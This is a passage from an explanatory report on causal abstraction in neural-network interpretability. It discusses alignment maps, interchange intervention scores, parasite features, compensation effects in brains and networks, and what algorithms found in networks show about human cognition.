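|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | Perfect | About 75% | Nearly perfect for both |
| Q, "P or R" | About 65% | Perfect | Perfect for both |

These scores are for the layer that the researchers had trained to carry the variables. Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while flexible maps barely distinguished the two. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the theorem is, because it comes from maps that researchers can learn in practice, tested on unseen examples.

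Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size when their weights were still random.

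The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they can't do the task. They can still score 100% because the map determines which activations the later layers receive after a swap. Swapping a sentence with itself would change nothing, so the model would give its usual wrong answers. The score therefore measures what the map and the model can do together, and gives very little information about what the model does alone.

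Training did affect how complicated the map had to be. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. The fit of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. This suggests that training gradually puts the variable into a form that the model's later layers can easily use. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally.

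Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the claim that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks of several layers. That claim overstates the experimental results, since most of the algorithms reached nearly perfect scores. It does hold for the equality-task algorithm that stores the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end, whose score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The flexible map scored over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but below 55% when there were 1.28 million, so it could memorise only the small set.

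The network had almost completely lost the first object. In its first layer, the two most similar states with the same pair of relations were about 20 times closer together than the two most similar states with different relations. The failure therefore shows that flexible maps have limits, and that what the network has learned affects where those limits are. There was also a more ordinary failure. No map worked for one of five further copies of the largest language model, even though that copy had learned the task, and Sutter and colleagues suspect their training settings were the cause.

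### A circuit that answers directly

In the earlier circuit, D1 records whether the shapes match, D2 is the final answer, and C copies D2. The map keeps D1 as B1 and recovers B2 by checking whether D1 equals D2. A map this complicated can hide the fact that neither D1 nor D2 alone records B2.

Suppose we want to set B1 to 0 without changing B2. B1 is D1, so we fix D1 at 0. But B2 must still record whether the faces match. With D1 at 0, D2 must therefore be 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, so we also have to replace D2's rule with "A3 differs from A4". The table shows the effect on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, where the shapes match and the faces don't.

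| | D1 | D2 | C | Recovered B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 fixed at 0, nothing else changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D1 fixed at 0 and D2's rule replaced | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When we set B1 to 0 in the original circuit, both relations count as "different", so the answer is "yes". The last row agrees with this. The middle row doesn't, because fixing D1 alone leaves the answer unchanged and disturbs the recovered B2. The replacement rule also depends on what else we have changed. If we were already holding B2 at 1, D2 would always have to be 0.

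By the definition, this circuit runs the original algorithm if we allow this map. But D1 has no effect on the answer, like the printed total on the cash register's receipt, and the step that compares the two relations appears only when we rewrite D2's rule. The difference would matter to a psychologist. If an injury left B1 stuck at 0, a child who used the original circuit would answer wrongly whenever the shapes matched, but the same injury to D1 would not affect a child who used the direct circuit. It is therefore misleading to say that both children use the same algorithm, even though the two circuits correspond under a suitable set of interventions.

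### Which maps should count?

One reply is to allow only linear maps. That would exclude the map for the direct circuit, because no weighted sum of D1 and D2, even with a constant added, is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. Another reason for the restriction is that each unit in a network starts by taking a weighted sum of earlier activations, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum reveals. Neuroscientists often make the same argument about neurons. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a causal variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map. A variable that needs several directions, such as a position on a circle, still counts as linear in this sense.

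Smaller networks provide a counterexample. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, learned to repeat sequences of symbols using "onion" representations. Each symbol has its own direction in the activations, and the symbol's position determines how far the activations extend in that direction. Suppose symbols in the first, second and third positions have sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence *a*, *b*, *a* then gives 1.01 in the direction for *a* and 0.1 in the direction for *b*. To change the last symbol to *b*, we must subtract 0.01 from the first number and add it to the second. Swapping the whole coordinate for *a* would affect every position where *a* occurs. We can read the sequence only by removing the largest layer of the onion, then the next largest, and so on.

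These networks repeat the sequences, so they must store the last symbol. A definition that allowed only linear maps would wrongly imply that the networks have no separate variable for it. Whether a map is linear can also depend on how we describe the variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2023 that a network trained on the board game Othello seemed to represent the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. Some neuroscientists find linear maps too permissive, and others find them too restrictive. So a linear map is a sensible first choice for an experiment, but the definition of "implementation" can't require one.

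We could instead allow any map and penalise complicated ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to propose ways of choosing between explanations of a network. One of their measures gives an explanation E the score

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would improve this score.

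Swapping B1 between the sixteen inputs gives 256 pairs of base and source. Suppose we score a map on these pairs, measuring both terms in bits and leaving out the circuit's own complexity. Guessing each answer would give the 256 results a probability of 1/2²⁵⁶, for a score of −256. A map that stored the right answer for every pair would make the results certain, but storing the answers would take 256 bits, so its score would also be −256, no better than guessing. A rotation that took 20 bits to describe and predicted every result would score −20. This comparison is a good way to express what is wrong with the maps in the proof.

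Choosing k is difficult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three ways to measure simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. These can rank explanations differently. An onion representation, for example, has a short description in words but needs a non-linear map. Researchers who use decoding had the same argument about how powerful a decoder should be, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it. Researchers can still plot the score against the complexity of the map and compare the curve with that of a network with random weights. That comparison would have revealed the perfect scores on the untrained language models without an agreed penalty.

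Some philosophers would restrict the maps in other ways. Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that the parts of the system must be natural, and others have suggested that they must already have suitable content. Both restrictions would rule out the maps in the proof. But it is hard to say which combinations of activations are natural, and in a trained network we are usually trying to discover the content of the internal states. Geiger and colleagues also point out that these restrictions need a justification beyond the interventionist account of explanation, since even a contrived map lets us control the network.

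None of these restrictions guarantees that only one algorithm will fit. Maxime Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Some of these cases are harmless, such as the equality circuit and the less detailed version that has a variable for only the first relation. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that analysed the same kind of network on the same task and proposed mechanisms that could not both be right, although each explanation seemed valid.

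### Prediction as a test

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, because the map lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms. They compare the theorem with earlier results showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have a corresponding internal structure. They think an implementation claim can be true without explaining much, and that a good explanation must also help us predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

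The control that the theorem offers is less useful than this suggests. To build the map in the proof, we have to know how the network responds to every relevant set of activations and what the algorithm predicts for every swap. Someone who already knew all this would learn nothing from the map. But there are good reasons to demand prediction even without accepting such a weak notion of implementation. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and we often want to know how it will behave after more training. Most tasks also have no exact boundary. For example, the equality task could use arrows as easily as faces.

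Experiments on language models provide some evidence that algorithms found with linear maps can pass this test. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and colleagues used such algorithms to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars falls within a range might be given the price in Turkish lira instead. Roughly, models answered correctly when they processed the new input with the same algorithm. Checking the internal variables helped predict whether a model would answer correctly, even for changes that could make other prediction methods fail.

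Sutter and colleagues ran a simpler test with the sentences about giving. In their main experiment, the same names could appear in both the examples used to learn the map and those used to test it. When they tested with different names, flexible maps no longer worked on the random language model. On the trained model, flexible maps still worked perfectly and linear maps scored fairly well. The maps for the random model probably depended on particular names, and those for the trained model on something more general.

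Passing a test on new examples is still not enough to show that a network runs an algorithm. In the equality task, the researchers generated objects at random, so every test used new ones, yet flexible maps scored over 80% on random networks. The maps were also tested on new examples when they fitted both algorithms to the networks with three pairs. A flexible map can apparently learn enough about a simple task to generalise by itself. The new inputs therefore need to differ from the old ones in a way the map could not have learned to handle, for example by using new names or a new currency.

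We can also distinguish algorithms that fit equally well by looking at learning. Suppose the faces are replaced with arrows, and each circuit stores its rules as tables of cases. The original circuit needs four new entries for B2, one for each pair of arrows, and can keep its rule for comparing the two relations. The direct circuit has to relearn D2 for all sixteen combinations of shapes and arrows. A child or network that did well after seeing each pair of arrows with only one pair of shapes would probably be using something like the original circuit.

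## How can an intervention mislead, in brains and in networks?

The maps in the last section misled because they were flexible enough to perform the network's computation themselves. An experiment can also mislead with a simple map or no map, because changing one part of a system often changes more than the researcher intended.

### When the rest of the system reacts

In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, another area that controls singing. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that temporarily silencing Nif disrupted the birds' learned courtship song at once, but after permanent damage to Nif, the song recovered by itself within days. Likewise, temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupts a learned movement that recovers after permanent damage.

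Suddenly silencing Nif ruins a bird's song, even though a bird without Nif can sing. Otchy and colleagues traced the problem to HVC, which has its own function in singing and was also disturbed by the sudden silencing. After permanent damage to Nif, HVC recovered over the same few days as the song, probably because its neurons adjusted to restore their usual level of activity.

Silencing Nif caused the song to break down, so it was a proper intervention in Woodward's sense. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Nif normally supplies part of the song. Hu and colleagues describe this as confusing causal relevance with causal role.

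Permanent damage can mislead too. *Methods matter*, a guide to techniques for disabling parts of animal brains, describes two areas that both connect to the circuits controlling eye movement. Animals soon recover from permanent damage to either area, but not from damage to both. A researcher who damaged only one area at a time, and tested the animals after they recovered, might conclude that neither area mattered. The guide presents this as a case where temporary and permanent damage gave different results. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth says such differences don't surprise him, because the brain works on several time scales and any one manipulation may show only part of the picture.

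The kind of disturbance also matters. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used 200-millisecond pulses of light to disturb the endings of Nif cells inside HVC while four birds sang. The pulses had no measurable effect on the song, although light changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds. Four birds are too few to rule out a small effect, but HVC can apparently tolerate some brief disturbances of its input.

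A trained network doesn't heal, because its weights stay fixed during an experiment, but its later layers still respond to changes an intervention makes to earlier ones. In a 2024 study cited by Hu and colleagues, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Later parts of the model partly compensated, by an amount that varied from one input to another.

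Suppose one head normally adds 3 to the score of the correct word and a later head adds 1. When we remove the first head, the later one receives a different input and adds 3. The total falls only from 4 to 3, so the first head seems to contribute 1 instead of 3. The later head's reaction hides some of the first head's contribution, unlike the reaction in the songbird, which exaggerated a part's contribution.

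Perfect access to a network largely solves this problem, because we can remove the first head while holding the later one at its normal value of 1. The total then falls by 3. Both measurements are correct. Removing the head alone measures how much the model would lose without it, while also holding the later head fixed measures how much the first head contributes when the model is intact. Nobody can yet silence Nif in a bird while holding every cell in HVC at its normal activity.

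### States that never occur naturally

Electrically stimulating either eye-movement area makes an animal's eyes jump. This shows that the area can move the eyes, but not that it normally does. The current also excites many neighbouring cells at once, a pattern the brain may never produce by itself.

Interchange interventions avoid this problem in the hand-built network because every swap of B1 produces activations that some ordinary input would also produce. Swaps along a learned direction may produce activations that no ordinary input would. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that such swaps can create an illusion, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disagreed in a reply. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute in *Parasite Features*.

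Suppose a layer contains three numbers, *a*, *c* and *d*, and the network outputs "same" if *c* + *d* is above zero and "different" otherwise. Later layers don't use *a*, although it differs between the two kinds of input. They would respond to a change in *d*, but *d* is 0 on every input. We take an input that produces "different" as the base and one that produces "same" as the source.

| | *a* | *c* | *d* | *c* + *d* | Answer |
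|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Different |
| Source | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Same |
| Swap *a* alone | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Different |
| Swap *d* alone | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Different |
| Swap along the direction halfway between *a* and *d* | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Same |

The last swap changes the answer even though it doesn't touch *c*, which the network uses. The answer changes because the swap turns the difference in *a* into a change in *d*, so this result doesn't show that the halfway direction carries the relation.

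Makelov and colleagues call such a result unfaithful because it relies on a direction that has no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues reply that a genuine variable may lie partly in such directions. In the example, *a* and *c* always change together, so the natural direction from "different" to "same" includes both. Swapping along that direction turns the base exactly into the source, and the answer changes for the right reason, even though part of what we swapped has no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues are right that this is harmless. The problem in the last row is that *d* is 1, which it never is on an ordinary input.

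In 2025, Satchel Grant and colleagues similarly distinguished harmless departures from normal activity, which have no effect on later layers, from harmful ones, which affect the result. In the last row, *a* = 0 and *d* = 1 are both unnatural, but only *d* is harmful, because it affects the answer. In a network, we can look for harmful departures by recording activations on very many inputs and comparing them with those after a swap. The same check on a brain would require recording far more cells, in far more situations, than experimenters can manage.

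### When the effect takes an unintended route

Even that check can fail. Sutter and colleagues describe swaps that work through what they call a parasite feature, which combines two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes, or at least that its activations vary along. One direction distinguishes two kinds of input, and the other changes the output.

Their main example uses a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A competent English model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". But the model may have one direction that records the subject's gender and another that affects whether the verb is singular or plural, and a swap could read the first and write to the second.

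We can see how by extending the formula from the study of fillers and gaps:

**b** + ((**s** − **b**) · **r**)**w**.

The swap now measures the difference between source and base along **r** and adds it to the base along **w**. In a rotation, **r** and **w** must be the same, but other reversible linear maps require only that **r** · **w** = 1.

Let *g* be −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. Let *n* be −2 for both, and suppose the model outputs "are" only if *n* is above 0. If the swap reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 2), copying from a feminine source to a masculine base changes (*g*, *n*) from (−1, −2) to (1, 2), and the model outputs "are". A rotation can't do this here, because it can raise *n* by at most half the difference in *g*, from −2 to −1.

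Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the variation inside each group. The link must be strong enough to change the output when the base and the source belong to different groups, but weak enough to leave it unchanged when they belong to the same group. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions. The proof assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers without intervention. The gender rule violates this assumption because swapping a sentence about a woman with itself changes nothing, and the model still says "is". So the example shows that a false variable can have large effects, but the false algorithm isn't strictly an abstraction of the model.

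In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. After rotating the activations, the maps could also stretch or tilt two of the coordinates. In Pythia-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, these maps let the subject's gender strongly affect the verb's number at many layers. Ordinary rotations had a weaker effect.

Their second experiment tested a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B uses a variable for carrying a one when it adds two-digit numbers, which it does with over 99% accuracy. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64, which involves a carry, with its value from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations. The slightly more flexible maps produced the predicted answers, which might seem to show that the model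 had the variable after all.

Three further tests suggest otherwise. In the first, Sutter and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the two-coordinate space and recorded the outputs. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. When they did the same for the genuine rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, each input already lay in the region that produced its own output.

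Second, they removed the two coordinates, and Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. The small drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because later layers might have compensated, as they do for missing attention heads.

The third test is the most convincing. Sutter and colleagues trained maps in which the carry changed the sum by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Each map gave the predicted answers at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible way of adding numbers uses a carry to change the sum by 3, so success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama carries in the normal way. Llama might still represent the carry in a form these maps can't capture.

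A parasite feature can also generalise to new words. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make reviews of entertainment seem positive and reviews of food seem negative, whatever adjectives the reviews contained. On 400 test pairs with new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic raised the probability of the intended label relative to the other label about 37-fold. As with the flexible maps, success on new examples of the same kind doesn't rule out a parasite feature. A better control is to try to learn an absurd effect from the same information, as in the third test.

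Full access doesn't prevent this error. In the songbird, the unintended route was a physical connection between two areas, which neuroscientists could look for. In the network, the search method creates the route, and full access gives the search more directions to choose from.

### When one average hides two kinds of input

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so 78% could mean that a hypothesis fails on random occasions or that it fails on one kind of input every time. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

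1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a place in the network that seems to carry the proposed variable.
3. Swap that variable between pairs of inputs, in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

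Their simplest example is a small language model trained to compute

*o*₅ = (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃,

where each of *o*₁ to *o*₃ is true half the time. DAS found a place where swaps matched the final answer, *o*₅, with an IIA of about 78%. The well-explained group consisted mainly of inputs for which "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was false. For these inputs, the answer is simply *o*₃, so the activations probably carried *o*₃ and not the final answer.

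We can check this explanation against the score. If the swap transfers only *o*₃, it gives the right result whenever *o*₃ is true in the source, which is half the time. Otherwise, it works only if "*o*₁ and *o*₂" has the same value in the base and the source. Since this value is true for a quarter of inputs, the two agree with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8. The expected IIA is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 ≈ 81%,

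close to the observed 78%. Li and colleagues then applied the method to "*o*₁ and *o*₂" and found a place where the model carried *o*₁. They conclude that the model combines the first two variables before it considers the third, instead of computing the equivalent "(*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃)".

High scores within a group can still be uninformative. In this example, the other group consisted of inputs for which "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was true. The answer for these inputs is always "true", so swaps within the group could hardly fail.

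The method is more informative about a task in which Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about them. The hypothesis was that the model finds an answer by the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed the swap test. The inputs that the hypothesis explained well were mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one, and it failed for most questions about the statements in between. A classifier that used only the position selected inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, while one that used the model's internal features reached 98%.

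This result is a reason for caution about Llama's algorithm for tracking beliefs, which also numbers items by their order. The stories in that study had only two characters and two containers, so none was in a middle position. The models and tasks differ, but it would be worth testing whether Llama still uses the algorithm in longer stories.

In a third test, Li and colleagues tried to isolate Llama-3.1-8B's information about the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%. It was about 98% within the group of English-speaking cities and within the group of Spanish-speaking cities, but mostly because a swap between cities that share a language should change nothing. The learned coordinates didn't represent language in general.

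Psychologists and neuroscientists face the same problem when they average over people or trials. They can sort results by stimulus or by person, but they usually can't rerun the same trial with hundreds of different swaps. Researchers with perfect access to a network can do this and sort the results by input, but having access doesn't ensure that they will. They should also describe in advance which inputs the hypothesis will explain well, or test their description on new inputs, since almost any hypothesis will work on inputs chosen because it works on them.

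### Could neuroscientists understand a microprocessor?

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' usual methods to a simulated MOS 6502, an old microprocessor whose connections are all known. They treated the three video games it ran as its behaviours. They could record any transistor perfectly and remove any one, as in the thought experiment that opened this report.

They found transistors whose removal stopped one game but not the others. A transistor performs a tiny step that many programs could use, and one game may depend on it when the others don't. The result therefore doesn't show that these transistors are specialized for that game, although researchers sometimes draw this kind of conclusion about brain areas. The other methods also produced orderly results that did not show how the chip processes information. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating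 Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, call the study sobering because engineers had designed this chip in neat modules, which should have made it easier to understand than a brain.

I think the main problem with the chip analyses was the lack of a hypothesis about what the parts computed. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors added two numbers could have swapped one of those numbers and checked the result. Chips also differ from brains in that losing one transistor can stop a chip completely, whereas brains lose cells without obvious harm. Removing single parts may therefore be more informative about brains when it does have an effect, but this difference doesn't explain why perfect recordings of the chip were so uninformative.

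### Checking the scores on known systems

Méloux and colleagues tested whether scores can be used to identify a correct hypothesis once someone has proposed it. They built ten systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known, including the same MOS 6502 chip, a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a transformer compiled from a known program. They then compared how more than 30 scores rated each system's correct description and deliberately wrong ones. Only the scores based on interventions reliably separated correct from incorrect descriptions.

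In six experiments, researchers designed subtle errors that are invisible in ordinary behaviour or appear only under certain interventions. They ran each experiment 100 times and used a standard statistical test to see whether a score distinguished the correct description from the wrong one. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected only two of the six errors, partly because it checks only the final output and can miss mistakes about intermediate variables.

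Their own score, the causal abstraction error or CAE, detected all six. In outline, it is

CAE = average of D(H_ν, τ(L_μ)),

where ν is an intervention on the high-level model, μ is a matching one on the low-level model, τ translates the low-level result, and D measures the difference between the two results. The interventions often set several variables at once. They also add noise to low-level variables that the description ignores, to check that these really make no difference. Without this noise, the CAE missed two of the six errors.

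The same researchers designed the errors and the winning score, so the score's success in all six experiments is weaker evidence than it seems. The noise also makes the CAE stricter than constructive abstraction. When we matched the equality circuit to the hand-built network, we ignored the second hidden layer. The match was correct, but noise in that layer would change the network's answer, and the CAE would count this as an error. We could fix that by assigning the second hidden layer to C along with the output. In one of the six experiments, the noise pushed the low-level system into states it would not otherwise reach, which made the correct description look worse.

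Most errors showed up within 30 interventions, but rare ones take more. In one case, the wrong description of a compiled transformer failed only when the first number in a list was the smallest. For a list of length ℓ, this happens with probability 1/ℓ, and the number of tests needed grew in proportion to ℓ. More generally, if a hypothesis fails on a fraction *p* of interventions, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, we need 299 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

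Researchers can use the CAE to check whether a description of the microprocessor is good, but not to produce one. Méloux and colleagues also accept that a sufficiently contrived map could pass this check.

### How precise is a score?

Researchers who estimate a score from a sample may keep adding swaps until the result looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as the average over a stated range of inputs and interventions, and calculates how far the estimate could be from it. If the number of tests *n* is fixed in advance, the error is at most

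√(log(2/δ) / 2*n*)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this is about 4.3 percentage points. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid when a researcher checks after every test and stops at will. The better version narrows quickly when results vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simpler one in most comparisons.

Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The proposed explanations were smaller networks, made by keeping some units or merging units to reduce a layer from 512 units to 256. Each intervention set a random selection of these units to the values they take for another image. The table shows how often the original and the smaller network then gave the same answer.

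| How the smaller network was made | Each unit swapped with probability 10% | Each unit swapped with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Even a random half of the units scored above 95% with mild swaps, but none of the explanations came close to 90% with stronger ones. A score therefore means little unless researchers state which interventions it covers.

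Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they give these results less weight in the average. This finds failures faster, but it can slow the confirmation of a good explanation. In one case, it took 131 tests instead of 64 to establish a score of at least 90%.

Asiaee points out that such guarantees apply to the estimate of a score, not to whether the score measures the right thing. With Sutter and colleagues' parasite features, for example, a map in which a carry changes a sum by 3 gave the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. If 1,000 new swaps gave the same result, the lower limit would be above 92%. We could then be very confident of a high score for a rule that nobody believes Llama uses.

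## What can an algorithm found in a network show about human cognition?

The language model Llama seems to work out the month six months after August by computing 14 and converting it to February. This doesn't directly show how people do it. But researchers make three kinds of claims about minds based on networks, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Possibility: a system of this kind can do the task | A network does the task on new examples, although nobody built in the ability |
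| Hypothesis: people may do the task as the network does | A well-tested algorithm in the network predicts something new about people, which researchers then test on people |
| Shared algorithm: people and the network do the task in the same way | Matching interventions on the person and the network both have the effects that one high-level model predicts |

### Proving that something is possible

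Geiger and colleagues cite Gary Marcus's 2001 work as an example of the view that neural networks could not generalise in the way the hierarchical equality task requires. The trained networks described earlier have since done so. Even one such network is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible, even if it is nothing like a child in other ways.

The networks succeeded only when they represented each object as a pattern across several units. If each object had its own input unit, a new object would activate a unit that had never been active in training. The weights leading from that unit would still have their random starting values, so training would not have prepared the network to treat the new object like the old ones. The pessimists were therefore right about networks of this kind, but their claim does not hold for all networks.

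The networks in the equality experiment contained variables for the two relations, as the equality circuit predicts, which shows that a network can learn such variables without having them built in. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the task can be done without anything like a symbol for "same". It also doesn't show that a child could learn the task this way, since the networks saw 1.92 million examples.

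Geiger and colleagues also use networks to test theories of explanation. They want to know what it takes for any system to carry out an algorithm, so the network doesn't have to resemble a person. They can check a proposed answer on a network because they can examine it completely. For example, flexible alignment maps fitted even untrained language models perfectly. A neuroscientist who used equally flexible maps on a brain might get the same perfect match but would have no untrained brain to compare it with.

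### A prediction about people

A more ambitious position is that networks can supply theories to psychology. Geiger and colleagues cite Whitman McGrath and colleagues (2024), Frank and Goodman (2025), and Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) for other uses of networks in cognitive science. Hu and colleagues caution that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world. A network trained on human sentences might predict them by a method that no speaker uses, so the hypothesis needs a test independent of the network analysis, such as an experiment on people.

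Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) carried out such a test in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They studied how people and networks make a verb agree with its subject. In "The boys under the tree know the farmers", for example, "know" has to agree with "boys", not the nearer noun "tree". Their networks were recurrent, a type that predates current language models, and had learned only to predict the next word.

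In an earlier study of a network trained on English, Lakretz and colleagues removed each of its 1,300 units in turn. Removing one unit brought long-distance subject-verb agreement down towards chance for singular subjects only, and removing another did the same for plural subjects only. Other units also encoded number, but they updated it at each new noun or verb, so they could help only when no other noun came between the subject and the verb.

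This mechanism should fail when one long-range agreement is nested inside another. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the network has to store the plural number of "boys" until it reaches "know" and the singular number of "father" until it reaches "watches". If the long-range units are already storing the number of "boys", they can't also store the number of "father". The table shows what information the network should have when it reaches the inner verb, "watches", which has to be singular.

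| Noun just before the inner verb | Long-range units | Short-range units |
|---|---|---|
| tree | Plural, from "boys" | Singular, from "tree" |
| trees | Plural, from "boys" | Plural, from "trees" |

In the second row, none of these units carries the singular number of "father", so the network should expect "watch" instead of "watches".

Lakretz and colleagues replicated the mechanism in an Italian network, for gender as well as number, and confirmed that it failed on these inner verbs. They then asked Italian speakers to detect agreement errors in similar sentences. People made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, as the mechanism predicts. The inner verb is closer to its subject, so people should have done better on it if distance were the only difficulty.

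The error patterns were similar in other ways, but people stayed above chance on the inner verb and the network fell below it. People must therefore have some way to track the inner subject that the network lacks. The experiment also doesn't show that people store number in a few specialised cells. Any memory that has trouble holding two subjects at once might produce the same asymmetry, for example because the nouns interfere with each other. The experiment is better evidence that people's memory is limited than that they store number the way the network does.

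Linguists often attribute people's grammatical mistakes to lapses of memory or attention, not to a lack of grammatical knowledge. Millière and Buckner suggest that we could sometimes excuse a language model's errors in the same way, but note that this requires independent evidence. Lakretz and colleagues had such evidence for their network, because they had found the units that were already in use, but for people they had only the errors.

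### When do two systems share an algorithm?

Causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to the claim that a person and a network use the same algorithm. Let L₁ be the network and L₂ a causal model of the person's brain. They share an algorithm H if H is a constructive abstraction of both φ₁(L₁) and φ₂(L₂) for some alignment maps φ₁ and φ₂ from an agreed class. The two maps can differ, so B2, the variable for whether the faces match, could correspond to scattered cells in a child's brain and to a rotated direction in a network.

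Whether two systems share an algorithm depends on how much detail H includes. Suppose Ana checks whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the two results. Ben checks the shapes, then decides in a single step whether the faces show the same relation. A model with a variable only for the shapes is true of both children, but the full equality circuit is true only of Ana. An injury that left the result for the shapes stuck at "different" would lead both children to the same wrong answers, while an injury to B2 could affect only Ana.

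Any two systems that always give the same answers share the least detailed model, in which the input causes the output. If we allowed every reversible map, any two networks that met the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem would also share every algorithm for their task. So a claim that a person and a network use the same algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies the high-level model and the permitted maps.

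Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to find out whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They first alter parts of each network that make no difference to the task, producing variants that should run the same algorithm as the original. They then measure how well a linear map can predict one network's activations from another's, in both directions.

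If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant should be no closer to other variants of its own network than to variants of the other network. Let *q* be the share of comparisons in which it is closer to its own. The score is

1 − |2*q* − 1|.

When *q* is 50%, the score is 1, because the activations don't reveal which network a variant came from. When *q* is 95%, the score is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. For each algorithm, they made 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms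 were related.

They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits to answer "Mary". The average scores within the families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier work, but the families also differ in design and training, and those differences alone could lower the score between them. The results from the 600 networks are more convincing, because networks that shared an algorithm varied in design and weights.

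The method could be very useful for networks, because researchers can study a small model in place of a large one if the two share an algorithm. It is much harder to apply to people, because researchers would have to know which parts of a brain are irrelevant to a task and then alter them.

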